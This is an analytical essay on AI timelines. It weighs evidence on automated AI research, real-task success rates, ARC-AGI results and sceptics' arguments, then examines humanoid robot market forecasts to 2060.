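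### AI that does AI research

Many people who expect human-level AI within a few years think AI progress will speed up because AI will do more of the work of improving AI. Research by a mostly automated laboratory might produce AGI much sooner, though the laboratory itself would not count as AGI.

OpenAI aims to safely build an automated AI researcher, according to its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, and its target date is March 2028. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from these figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year,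 as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Six months of data is thin evidence for such a projection. The share can't grow 26-fold again because it can't exceed 100%, so the projected date depends on assumptions about how growth will slow.

Some company employees with a stake in rapid AI progress have reservations about it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who work for neither company, and others in a September 2026 paper. It cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

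Outside the companies, the best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. AI 2027 extended a scale of task lengths like METR's and assumed that AI that is good at coding would speed up AI research. In its fast scenario, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take months by late 2026 and more than a year by the end of 2027. The project has since revised its forecasts, and in April 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months.

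METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up research. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic could remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In the published conclusions, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, not doing research independently.

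Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. If each had contributed half and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

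Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the rate of discovering better methods is proportional to √(researchers' labour × computing power for experiments). If computing power stays the same, doubling or tripling that rate takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff report a boost of about 12 times.

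If better AI provides still more labour, the speed-up could compound, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. But in her model, discoveries grow with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour yields only about three times as many discoveries unless companies also expand their computing power for experiments. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to limit progress within 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in its current view.

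The staff's figure of 12 is weak support for Cotra's estimate of ten. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Counting output also has problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

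Analysts also disagree about what caused the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that Anthropic's public models improved quickly partly because the company was catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not grow faster than before. Both findings could be true if the extra money went to experiments and staff.

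AI working by itself has had less dramatic results in a public test, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already heavily optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Even the best agents were cheaper than people only for budgets below about $3,300. The test covers one narrow problem and was run before the newest models came out, but its results fit with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly speeds up people who still choose the ideas.

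Revenue matters because it can pay for the computing power researchers need to test whatever AI suggests. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth rate can rise even if no company is growing faster than before, because OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic is becoming a larger part of the total. Revenue on this scale can pay for several more years of larger computers, but it doesn't show how much more capable they will make AI.

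### Success on real research tasks

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that from March to October, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. October's results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

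These figures can support either side, depending on the success rate. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's pair of results, gives rough horizons to compare with METR's chart.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
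| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% estimate is less reliable because it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

Naam reaches a similar figure for 80% success using a different method. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, he estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. In September he interpreted OpenAI's first set of figures as showing no growth. With the November data, he now says the horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict.

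He also calculates that METR-style estimates for current models, based on a broad index of benchmarks, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon. Some of that gap comes from the people METR times, who may take up to ten times as long as a specialist who knows the project. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three to be explained by messier work. OpenAI's researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

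Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of AI 2027, based on how much Anthropic's research has sped up, as judged mainly by benchmark scores. Naam looks instead at how long a task AI can reliably finish at work, and says the original scenario overestimates this by more than 100 times. Benchmark scores could keep rising quickly while people still have to check and repair most of what an agent produces.

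Naam's low starting point doesn't rule out human-level AI within ten years. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes about 9.3 doublings. AI would get there in early 2032 if each doubling took seven months, and by late 2036 if each took 13. But the calculated rise from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months corresponds to a doubling time of about 19 months, which would push the date into the early 2040s. Two rough estimates so close together can't settle the rate, but they show how much the ten-year forecast depends on AI becoming reliable at real work nearly as fast as it has improved on benchmarks.

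## The case that human-level AI is decades away

People who expect human-level AI to take much longer can accept all of METR's data. Some think today's training methods leave out an ability that most human work depends on, so more of the same training won't produce it. Others think the methods may well be good enough but progress will slow, because the remaining problems are hard or because companies can't keep increasing computing power at the current rate.

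Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI, while Andrej Karpathy and Toby Ord mainly doubt that it will arrive soon. Neither doubt by itself implies that human-level AI is decades away. Researchers might take three years or 30 to develop a missing ability, and a slowdown makes little difference if AI is already near human level when progress slows.

### Predicting the results of actions

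LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to co-found AMI Labs. He argues that an agent can't plan unless it can predict what its actions will do. In January 2026, he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

LeCun thinks AI still lacks a world model, which predicts the next state of the world, f(s, a), from its present state, s, and a possible action, a. A planner can try many sequences of actions in the model and pick the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Someone carrying a full tray through a crowded room does this constantly, using mostly unwritten knowledge of trays and crowds. LeCun wants AI to learn world models from video. His model would predict what happens to objects rather than the colour of every pixel, so it could predict that a car will stop without predicting how each leaf beside the road will move.

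LeCun has a financial interest in this view, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion (Brown University, 2026). At Brown, he dismissed the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence. His evidence is mostly what machines still can't do. At a conference in the summer of 2026, he said language models are essentially useless on signals such as video and industrial sensor data (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He blames this for the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

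The best recent evidence against LeCun's view comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and used them to plan its moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one maze game with moving guards, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is planning with a world model, and it came from a company whose approach LeCun considers a dead end. But the games are turn-based and deterministic (the same move in the same position always has the same result), which makes them much more predictable than trays or crowds.

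LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for definitions of human-level AI that include physical work. It is weaker for work like accounting, because although an accountant needs to predict how a client or a tax office will react, text contains a great deal about both. Even for physical work, companies could add video and robot data to their existing models. LeCun's own examples suggest that one piece of evidence against him would be a language model that had learned to control a robot in homes it had never seen.

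### Learning on the job

In October 2025 Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work like employees. In the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. He based the date on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed or fail, not on a calculation. A decade from then is 2035, a year after the date by which Scott Alexander gives AGI even odds of arriving, so Karpathy is a sceptic mainly by comparison with people who expect it in the 2020s. He also expects AI in ten years to be a giant neural network that learns in much the same way as today's.

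One of the gaps Karpathy listed was continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what he calls a hazy recollection of everything it read. Its context window holds the text of the current task, which it can use much more precisely, like working memory. When a new session starts with an empty window, the model loses whatever it worked out in the last one.

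Patel estimated how much Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights, stores per token (a word or piece of a word). Training on 15 trillion tokens stores about 0.07 bits per token in the weights, while the context window takes up about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not useful knowledge, but they help explain why a model answers questions about a book chapter better when the chapter is in its context window than when it appeared only in its training text.

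An AI employee would have to move what it learned during the day from its context window into its weights. Karpathy compares this to what people seem to do in their sleep. The model might review the day's work, generate practice examples from it, and use them to adjust a small set of extra weights for that one user. It would have to do this without damaging its existing knowledge.

Longer context windows and written notes can partly make up for the lack of continual learning. A note can record that a client hates phone calls, but it's much harder to write down how an experienced editor recognises a bad draft. Patel suggested that continual learning might emerge by itself if companies reward models for remembering things across many sessions. Karpathy was doubtful because the models would still start each session from the same weights.

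Sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs, also matters. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of teenagers in Florida, who need 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence. For a common job, more data can make up for inefficient learning. A company can collect driving records from thousands of cars, train one model on them and copy it into every car. But a small firm's unusual way of handling insurance claims may produce only a few dozen examples a year, and AI that needs 10,000 would never learn it.

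Karpathy thinks reinforcement learning wastes experience too. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem 100 times and gets three attempts right. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including mistakes that didn't prevent a correct answer. A person would review the solution and work out which steps had helped. The 100 results carry only about 19 bits of information, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters. The waste gets worse as tasks get longer, because a project that takes a month still produces only one final result.

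Some of Karpathy's case was out of date within months. In October 2025 he said agents were bad at code unlike anything on the internet, which was one reason he doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research. Agents kept trying to replace his custom code with the standard version while he was building a small chatbot called nanochat. By December he was leaving 80% of his coding to agents, up from 20% in November, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still complained that they build on wrong assumptions without checking and don't ask for clarification.

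Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, so he now has a stake in rapid progress (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). By October he was saying that advanced agents could do in weeks some highly technical work that had taken top professionals years, although most professionals still saw only modest benefits (Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*). These remarks show that he changed his mind about coding agents, but they don't bear directly on continual learning. His 2025 standard for success there still applies, which is that an employer would have to prefer the agent to a human employee or intern.

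### What the ARC-AGI tests measured

A fair test of sample efficiency gives people and AI the same unfamiliar problem and compares how much experience each needs. The ARC-AGI tests come close to this. François Chollet created the first in 2019, with about 1,000 puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. AI made almost no progress on them for five years, until OpenAI's reasoning models arrived in 2024, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. By the end of 2025, the best models scored above 90%, as Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports.

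Scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 also rose fast. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, compared with 60% for the average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Push to Talk later said the best models were approaching 90%.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. The score depends on both whether the AI finishes and how many actions it uses compared with that baseline, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that it completed half the games.

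When the ARC-AGI-3 test launched, the best models scored below 1%. Harvey (2026) concluded in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that AI couldn't work things out without a tutorial "at all". Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. On 3 September, a little over five months after the launch, Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions that suited it better.

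The model was the same in both cases, but the harness (the software that connects a model to the test) was different. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses context management that OpenAI designed, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

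| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. The 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own tools.

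The difference between the harnesses is more relevant to the argument about continual learning than either score. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's context management and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. Karpathy was right that poor memory was holding models back, at least on this kind of task. But better context management fixed most of the problem without changing the weights, and made the test cheaper to run.

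ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even once AI could finish the games. With OpenAI's context management, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This result makes it hard to argue that language models need huge numbers of examples to learn a new task. Their original training still takes far more text than anyone could read, but a company that wants to use a trained model cares mostly about how much more experience the model needs to learn the company's work.

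A high score on these games doesn't show that an AI could learn a new job. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player learns quickly whether a move worked. A new employee may have to find out which of two managers to listen to, and may not discover for months that a decision was bad. They also have to remember what they learned months earlier, which the test doesn't require. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said before the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

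That position is reasonable, but it weakens the tests as evidence that human-level AI is far off. If low scores show that AI lacks a basic human ability, high scores should be at least some evidence that it has that ability. On all three tests, an apparently fundamental weakness mostly disappeared, and on the latest test this took less than six months. People who now name continual learning or open-ended work as the obstacle may be right, but they need a reason to expect it to last longer than the earlier weaknesses did.

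### Reasoning beyond familiar cases

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks don't reliably apply what they learn to cases unlike their training data. He thinks they need to be combined with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and variables as ordinary computer programs do.

One of Marcus's main examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Apple researchers found in 2025 that language models could solve it with a few discs but failed completely with more. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a 2026 Tufts University study that tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The best of them solved a three-block version 34% of the time, and none could solve a four-block version.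 A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time and the four-block version 78% of the time, although it had never seen the four-block version either.

These failures need careful interpretation because the puzzle gets much longer with each added disc. With n discs it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 15 for four discs and 1,023 for ten. A player who understood the method perfectly but slipped once in every 1,000 moves would solve the four-disc version more than 98% of the time and the ten-disc version only 36% of the time. The Tufts result is harder to explain this way. If three blocks took seven moves, a 34% success rate would mean about 86% accuracy per move. About 10% of attempts at the 15-move version should then have succeeded, but none did. That fits Marcus's view, though a 10% success rate could easily produce no successes in a handful of attempts.

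An agent that can write a short program doesn't need to carry out 1,023 moves itself. In an ARC-AGI-3 setup that allowed code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own search algorithms, planners and models of each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models.

It supports Marcus's view of what AI needs but weakens the case for a late date for human-level AI. Marcus said in 2025 that anyone who thought language models were a direct route to AGI capable of transforming society was kidding themselves. If a system with a language model at its core can build the symbolic part when needed, the industry may not have to start again with a different method.

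Marcus now says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. OpenAI's agents still fail most of the longer tasks its own researchers give them, which gives his view some support. Better evidence is scarce. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, counts the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap include a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

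Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September that AGI had arrived, but Marcus replied that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Marcus has also set out ten requirements for AGI in a bet, which makes his standard clearer than usual. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like requirements for superintelligence. If so, AI could do most office work without meeting all ten.

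### Slower growth in computing power

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies the future of AI, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. If error follows a power law, ten times the computing power reduces it by only about 11%. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in computing power, which can't go on forever, so progress could slow even if AI isn't missing any particular ability. But nobody knows how prediction error translates into useful work, and small reductions in error have come with large gains in ability so far.

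For a while, reinforcement learning gave companies a cheaper way to improve models. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), Ord estimated that companies could increase the computing power for reinforcement learning about tenfold before they were spending as much on it as on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. If pre-training costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning 0.1, that tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.1 to 2. The next raises it to 11, and the one after that to 101. Ord thought companies could also afford the second tenfold increase, but that increases after the first would no longer be cheap.

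He therefore expected only a small slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't contradict his forecast. He even warned that METR's time horizons might keep growing because companies were spending more on running the models, and that benchmarks exaggerate progress on skills that a computer can't check. Steady gains throughout 2027 and 2028 on work that is hard to check, without sharply rising costs, would be strong evidence against his forecast.

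*Slowdown After 2028* shows how a slowdown could delay human-level AI by decades. It argues that companies can't keep increasing the computing power used for training at the present rate beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then, and that natural text for training will run out at around the same time. Computing power would then grow three to four times more slowly, so repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. For example, a thousandfold increase takes 5.5 years if computing power grows 3.5-fold a year, but more than 20 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

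The condition about commercial success matters a lot, because AI companies' revenue has been growing several-fold a year. Another objection is that even if spending levels off, better methods let developers get the same result with less computing power. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* puts this gain at about threefold a year. Multiplying this gain by the growth in computing power gives the growth in effective computing power. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take at different rates.

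| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly gain from better methods | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.9 years |
| 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 years |
| 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 9.3 years |
| 1.4-fold | None | 20.5 years |

If methods kept improving at the old rate, the slowdown would cause a delay of only about two years. But in Cotra's model, discoveries depend on computing power as well as labour. The second row is therefore probably too optimistic once growth in computing power slows, unless AI provides a great deal of extra labour. The last row is too pessimistic, since it assumes that researchers stop finding improvements altogether. A delay of several years seems easier to defend than one of several decades.

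The main disagreement between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is also about how well AI can improve methods without more computing power. In a November 2026 discussion with Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo said that fully automated AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects it to fairly quickly remove weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence for such a strong feedback loop, and gives it a 10 to 20% chance within three years.

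Erdil's median date for full automation is nevertheless 2040, while AI researchers gave 2098 for the automation of all occupations. He also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The games would be a broader test of learning than ARC-AGI-3, and the laundry would bear on LeCun's doubts about AI in the physical world.

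## Forecasts and roadmaps for humanoid robots, from 2026 to 2060

Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, but those robots could still be many years from doing most physical work. Few forecasters give a date for that. They usually predict humanoid sales, the number of humanoids in use, or the industry's revenue. Most of these forecasts come from company founders, investment banks and consultancies, nearly all of whom stand to profit from a robot boom.

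### The next five years

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, argues that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself, according to a late-2026 article in Hindustan Times. He thinks AI can already plan complicated jobs, so once a robot can reliably perform each skilled movement, AI will be able to combine them. But long jobs require very reliable movements. If assembling a robot took 200 movements and the machine got each one right 99% of the time, it would assemble only 13% of robots without a mistake. At 99.9%, it would assemble 82% without a mistake. A robot that noticed and corrected its own errors could do the job with less reliable movements.

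Elon Musk's nearest target is to sell Tesla's Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, although he has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). Tesla could meet this target with a robot that does very little, since other companies already sell humanoids like that.

The consultancy Bain makes a stronger claim, that robots will probably be able to do a wide range of physical tasks within five years, for about the same cost as human labour or less. Its latest funding figures are for 2024, so the five years probably end around 2030. But Bain tells most companies that it's too soon to spend heavily on humanoids, and advises them to experiment with prototypes.

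*Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment bank William Blair, also describes an industry consensus that meaningful commercial deployments are roughly five years away. Only two years earlier, many people had thought general-purpose humanoids might take decades. The bank bases the five-year figure on conversations with people in the industry, who have reasons to be hopeful. It also discloses that it does business, or seeks to, with companies it covers. Its analysts call the timeline "opaque".

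Bank of America expects annual shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, nearly doubling every year. Some earlier forecasts now look far too low. In April 2025, a market forecast published by RoboticsTomorrow put shipments at just over 40,000 in 2032, less than half of what Bank of America expects for 2026. Morgan Stanley began 2026 by forecasting 14,000 units for China, then doubled that figure and had raised it again by June, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2025 was closer. Taibo reports that the bank had expected 20,000 units worldwide and later estimated the total at 15,000 to 20,000.

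Forecasts of sales a year or two ahead therefore haven't generally been too high. But more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, so sales can grow for some time without robots taking over much ordinary work.

### Why forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of 50

The market research firm Interact Analysis has the lowest of the main forecasts for 2035. Its *Humanoid robot revenue to reach 15bn by 2035* (2026) predicts shipments of just over 700,000 and a commercial turning point in 2032, provided that humanoids become economically viable. Du and Isayama's *Humanoid Robot* (2024), written for Goldman Sachs, forecasts 1.4 million. In *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger expects 10 million in its baseline scenario and 30 million in its optimistic one.

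The last column of the table divides revenue by units to find the average price that each forecast implies.

| Forecast for 2035 | Units shipped that year | Revenue | Implied average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis, May 2026 | 0.7 million | $15 billion | $21,000 |
| Du and Isayama, January 2024 | 1.4 million | $38 billion | $27,000 |
| Roland Berger, baseline, April 2026 | 10 million | $300 billion | $30,000 |
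| Roland Berger, optimistic, April 2026 | 30 million | $750 billion | $25,000 |

The highest revenue forecast is 50 times the lowest, but the highest price forecast is less than one and a half times the lowest. The forecasters roughly agree on what a humanoid will cost in 2035 but disagree on how many people and companies will want one at that price, which depends mostly on what it can do.

Roland Berger's optimistic revenue figure is also hard to reconcile with its own prices. Its component figures imply sales of about 15 million advanced robots at $20,000 to $30,000 each, and 15 million entry-level ones at $8,000 to $10,000. Those sales would bring in at most $600 billion, which is $150 billion less than the headline figure. The rest may come from something other than the robots themselves.

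Roland Berger sells strategy advice, and much of its study tells manufacturers how to enter the market. Goldman Sachs discloses that it does or seeks business with the companies it covers. These interests could easily push forecasts up, but they can't fully explain the differences between them, because Goldman's forecast is much closer to the market research firm's than to Roland Berger's.

Goldman Sachs's forecast rose sharply and then seems to have settled. In early 2023, the bank expected a market of $6 billion in 2035. A year later, Goldman Sachs (2024) raised this to $38 billion, mainly because AI had improved faster than its analysts expected. More recently, the bank estimated that South Korean companies would make 30% of the world's humanoid robots in 2035, or about 412,000. That implies a world total of 1.37 million, almost exactly the number in the 2024 forecast.

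### Where 1.4 million robots would work

Du and Isayama support their forecast by estimating possible demand. They calculated how many robots four dangerous kinds of work and car manufacturing would need if humanoids replaced 5%, 10% or 15% of the workers. The worker numbers in the table are worked backwards from their results, assuming one robot replaces one person.

| Kind of work | Implied workers | Robots at 5% | Robots at 15% |
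|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 10.3 million | 514,000 | 1,543,000 |
| Car manufacturing | 8.7 million | 434,000 | 1,301,000 |
| Hazardous chemicals | 2.0 million | 98,000 | 296,000 |
| Disaster rescue | 1.8 million | 89,000 | 269,000 |
| Nuclear reactor maintenance | 0.2 million | 11,000 | 31,000 |
| Total | 22.9 million | 1.1 million | 3.4 million |

Tripling the share of workers replaced triples the forecast demand. The analysts assumed the three values for this share instead of working them out from what robots can do. Statisticians can count coal miners fairly well, but nobody knows whether humanoids will replace 15% of them or none.

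Coal mines account for 45% of the demand. Mining companies could keep people out of danger with specialised machines instead of humanoids, and they may employ fewer miners by 2035 for other reasons. Without coal mines, the 5% case falls from 1.1 million robots to about 630,000.

These jobs also couldn't support sales of 1.4 million a year for long. Du and Isayama assume a robot lasts five years, so constant sales at that level would eventually produce a fleet of seven million. That is about 30% of the number of workers in the table, or twice the highest share the analysts considered. To sustain those sales, humanoids would have to take a much larger share of these jobs or be used elsewhere, perhaps in homes. Du and Isayama say it is still unclear whether a general-purpose robot can handle household work such as caring for elderly people.

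To estimate when companies would start buying, the analysts compared the robot's cost with the value of its work. A simple version of that calculation is

payback time = P / (e × w − m)

where P is the robot's price, w is what one worker costs per year, m is the robot's yearly running cost, and e is how many workers' output the robot produces. Goldman's version assumes that e is 2, meaning that a humanoid does the work of two people.

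Suppose a robot costs $150,000, a worker costs $40,000 a year, and running the robot costs $10,000 a year. If the robot does two people's work, it pays for itself in just over two years. If it does one person's work, it takes five years, by which time it has worn out. If it does half a person's work, it takes 15 years. A robot that does a quarter of a person's work would save no money even if it were free, because the $10,000 of labour it replaces each year only covers its running cost.

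With e set at 2, Goldman's Du and Isayama concluded that humanoids would become economically viable in factories between 2024 and 2027 and for consumers between 2028 and 2031. In May 2026, Interact Analysis reported that companies were not yet using humanoids as commercial workers at scale, and that demand came from small deployments, subsidies and partnerships. The factory forecast could still come true in 2027, but most of its window has passed. Goldman has therefore been more accurate about how many robots companies would make than about when the robots would become economically viable.

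### Fleets of a billion or more

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla says there could be a billion two-legged robots by 2040. Global HR Community's *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024) quotes him and cites Musk's forecast that a humanoid will cost $20,000.

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts about a billion humanoid robots in 2050, ten years later than Khosla's forecast. The bank expects adoption to be slow until the mid-2030s, partly because it thinks the technology for a general-purpose home robot will take about another decade. It expects adoption to accelerate after that.

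Morgan Stanley examined 831 types of job and forecast that the United States would have 40,000 humanoids by 2030, 8 million by 2040 and 63 million by 2050. It has since raised its 2050 forecast to 77.7 million. Morgan Stanley's *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?* says the original 63 million could affect 40% of employees and roughly $3 trillion in pay. Forty per cent of American workers is about 64 million people, so the bank seems to count one robot for each affected worker. The pay comes to about $48,000 per robot, close to an ordinary salary. The 2050 forecast therefore depends mostly on which jobs the analysts think a humanoid could do. The adoption curve determines when the robots arrive, and it implies that the number in the United States will grow 200-fold in the 2030s.

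Morgan Stanley values the world market for humanoid robots in 2050 at $5 trillion a year. Jonas and Zhong (2025), in *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy*, explain that this is the value of the robots sold to maintain a fleet of roughly a billion. That is $5,000 a year for each robot in the fleet, which fits a $50,000 robot that lasts ten years or a $15,000 robot that lasts three. These are the bank's 2050 prices for rich and poorer countries respectively, so its total depends on how long robots last and where people buy them.

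In its baseline scenario, Roland Berger expects companies to sell 100 million humanoids in 2050, for a total of $2 trillion. If each robot lasted ten years, sales at that rate would maintain a fleet of one billion, the number Morgan Stanley forecasts. The two forecasts may therefore agree on the number of robots, even though Morgan Stanley's market is two and a half times as large in dollars. Roland Berger's optimistic scenario doubles both unit sales and revenue.

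Bank of America predicts three billion humanoids by 2060, with 62% of them in homes. Most of the difference from Morgan Stanley's forecast comes from households.

| Forecast | Year | Used at work | Used at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2050 | 930 million | 80 million |
| Bank of America | 2060 | 1.1 billion | 1.9 billion |

The banks' forecasts for robots at work are close, considering that they are for years a decade apart. But for both to be right about homes, households would have to add well over 1.5 billion robots during the 2050s. Morgan Stanley's household figures also seem inconsistent. It expects 3% of Chinese households to own a humanoid in 2050, for a total of about 4 million robots, but 4 million is 3% of only 133 million households, far fewer than China has.

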